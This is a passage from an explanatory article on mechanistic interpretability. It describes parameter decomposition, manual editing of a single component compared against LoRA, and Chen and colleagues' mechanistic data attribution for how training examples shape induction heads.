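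Those 205 pieces reproduce the model only roughly. The original model had a loss of 2.71, compared with 2.94 to 3.02 when only the important pieces were switched on, depending on the cutoff for importance. The original model reached that range after 8% to 12% of its training.

One case study shows how switching off the parts of a model that seem unimportant can mislead. Given "< u , v", the model predicted ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant pieces from the second layer's attention output lowered this to 0.015. But when the researchers first switched off all the pieces that seemed unimportant, the same removal left the probability at almost 1. From the second test alone, they might have concluded that the attention layer had no role.

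#### Editing one piece

Because each piece has separate read and write directions, a developer can change what it writes without changing what activates it. In the toy matrix, B writes in the direction (1, −1). Changing this to (0, 5) gives a matrix with rows (2, 2) and (7, −3). The input (1, 1) still produces (4, 4), but (1, −1) now produces (0, 10) instead of (2, −2).

Bushnaq and colleagues made this kind of edit to a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its output direction to favour the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. They compared the edit with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects on nearby text than the manual edit, but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both.

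The edit shows that a person can use these pieces to make a predictable change without training examples, but this may not work for most behaviours. The researchers acknowledge that they picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them.

The decomposition also withstands only limited adversarial search. After 20 search steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered outputs was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can completely change the output. It is unclear how much of this is a fault in the decomposition, because the search can also add up tiny random effects from pieces that normally play no part.

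Size is another limit. An 8-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, is about 120 times larger than the one they decomposed. Even a good list of pieces doesn't fully explain the output, because it doesn't describe how the pieces combine to calculate it.

### From a component back to its training data

Finding the component behind an answer raises the question of how the component got there. Chen and colleagues, whose experiments with induction heads appeared at the start, call their approach *mechanistic data attribution*. It uses an influence function with two changes. The function includes only the parameters of the chosen component, θ_c, and replaces the probability of an answer with a measure f of how well the component does its job:

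influence of z = −∇f(θ_c)ᵀ H_c⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_c)

Here z is a training example, L is its loss, and H_c is the Hessian for the component's parameters. For an induction head, f can measure how strongly the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. A positive result means giving z more weight in training should strengthen the head.

The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total estimated influence. The examples that mattered for one induction head also mattered for the others, but much less for unrelated heads. Several heads therefore seem to learn the same general way of copying patterns from these examples.

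No small set of examples was essential to forming the induction heads, as the deletion experiments had suggested. The influential examples were spread evenly over the period studied, even though the heads formed quite suddenly. When Chen and colleagues blocked learning from 95% of the examples in that period, the heads still grew stronger. The researchers conclude that the heads develop gradually as training examples accumulate.

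Chen and colleagues also tested whether the heads help a model use its context, measured by how much better the model predicts tokens late in a long passage than near the beginning. Deleting influential examples weakened both the heads and this ability, and repeating the examples strengthened both. This is stronger evidence than a correlation in an ordinary training run. But repetitive text might also improve the use of context through other components, and the researchers concede that hidden factors remain possible.

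Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential training examples for a 14-million-parameter model and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text to the training data raised induction-head scores by 10% to 16% in four models. In the largest, which had 160 million parameters, text based instead on that model's own influential examples raised the score by less than 3%. Developers may therefore be able to use a small model to find useful patterns before training a larger one.

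To apply this to the bridge, the town's developers would need the training text and a component that supplies "1931". The retraining experiments covered only induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token, both of which handle patterns found throughout the training data. A component for a single date might depend on far fewer examples, or might not exist as a separate unit.

The formula also leaves out indirect effects. An induction head can rely on an earlier head that records which token came before. Training text that improves the earlier head therefore helps the induction head too, but the formula doesn't count this effect. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole path, but this would mix the two heads' effects.
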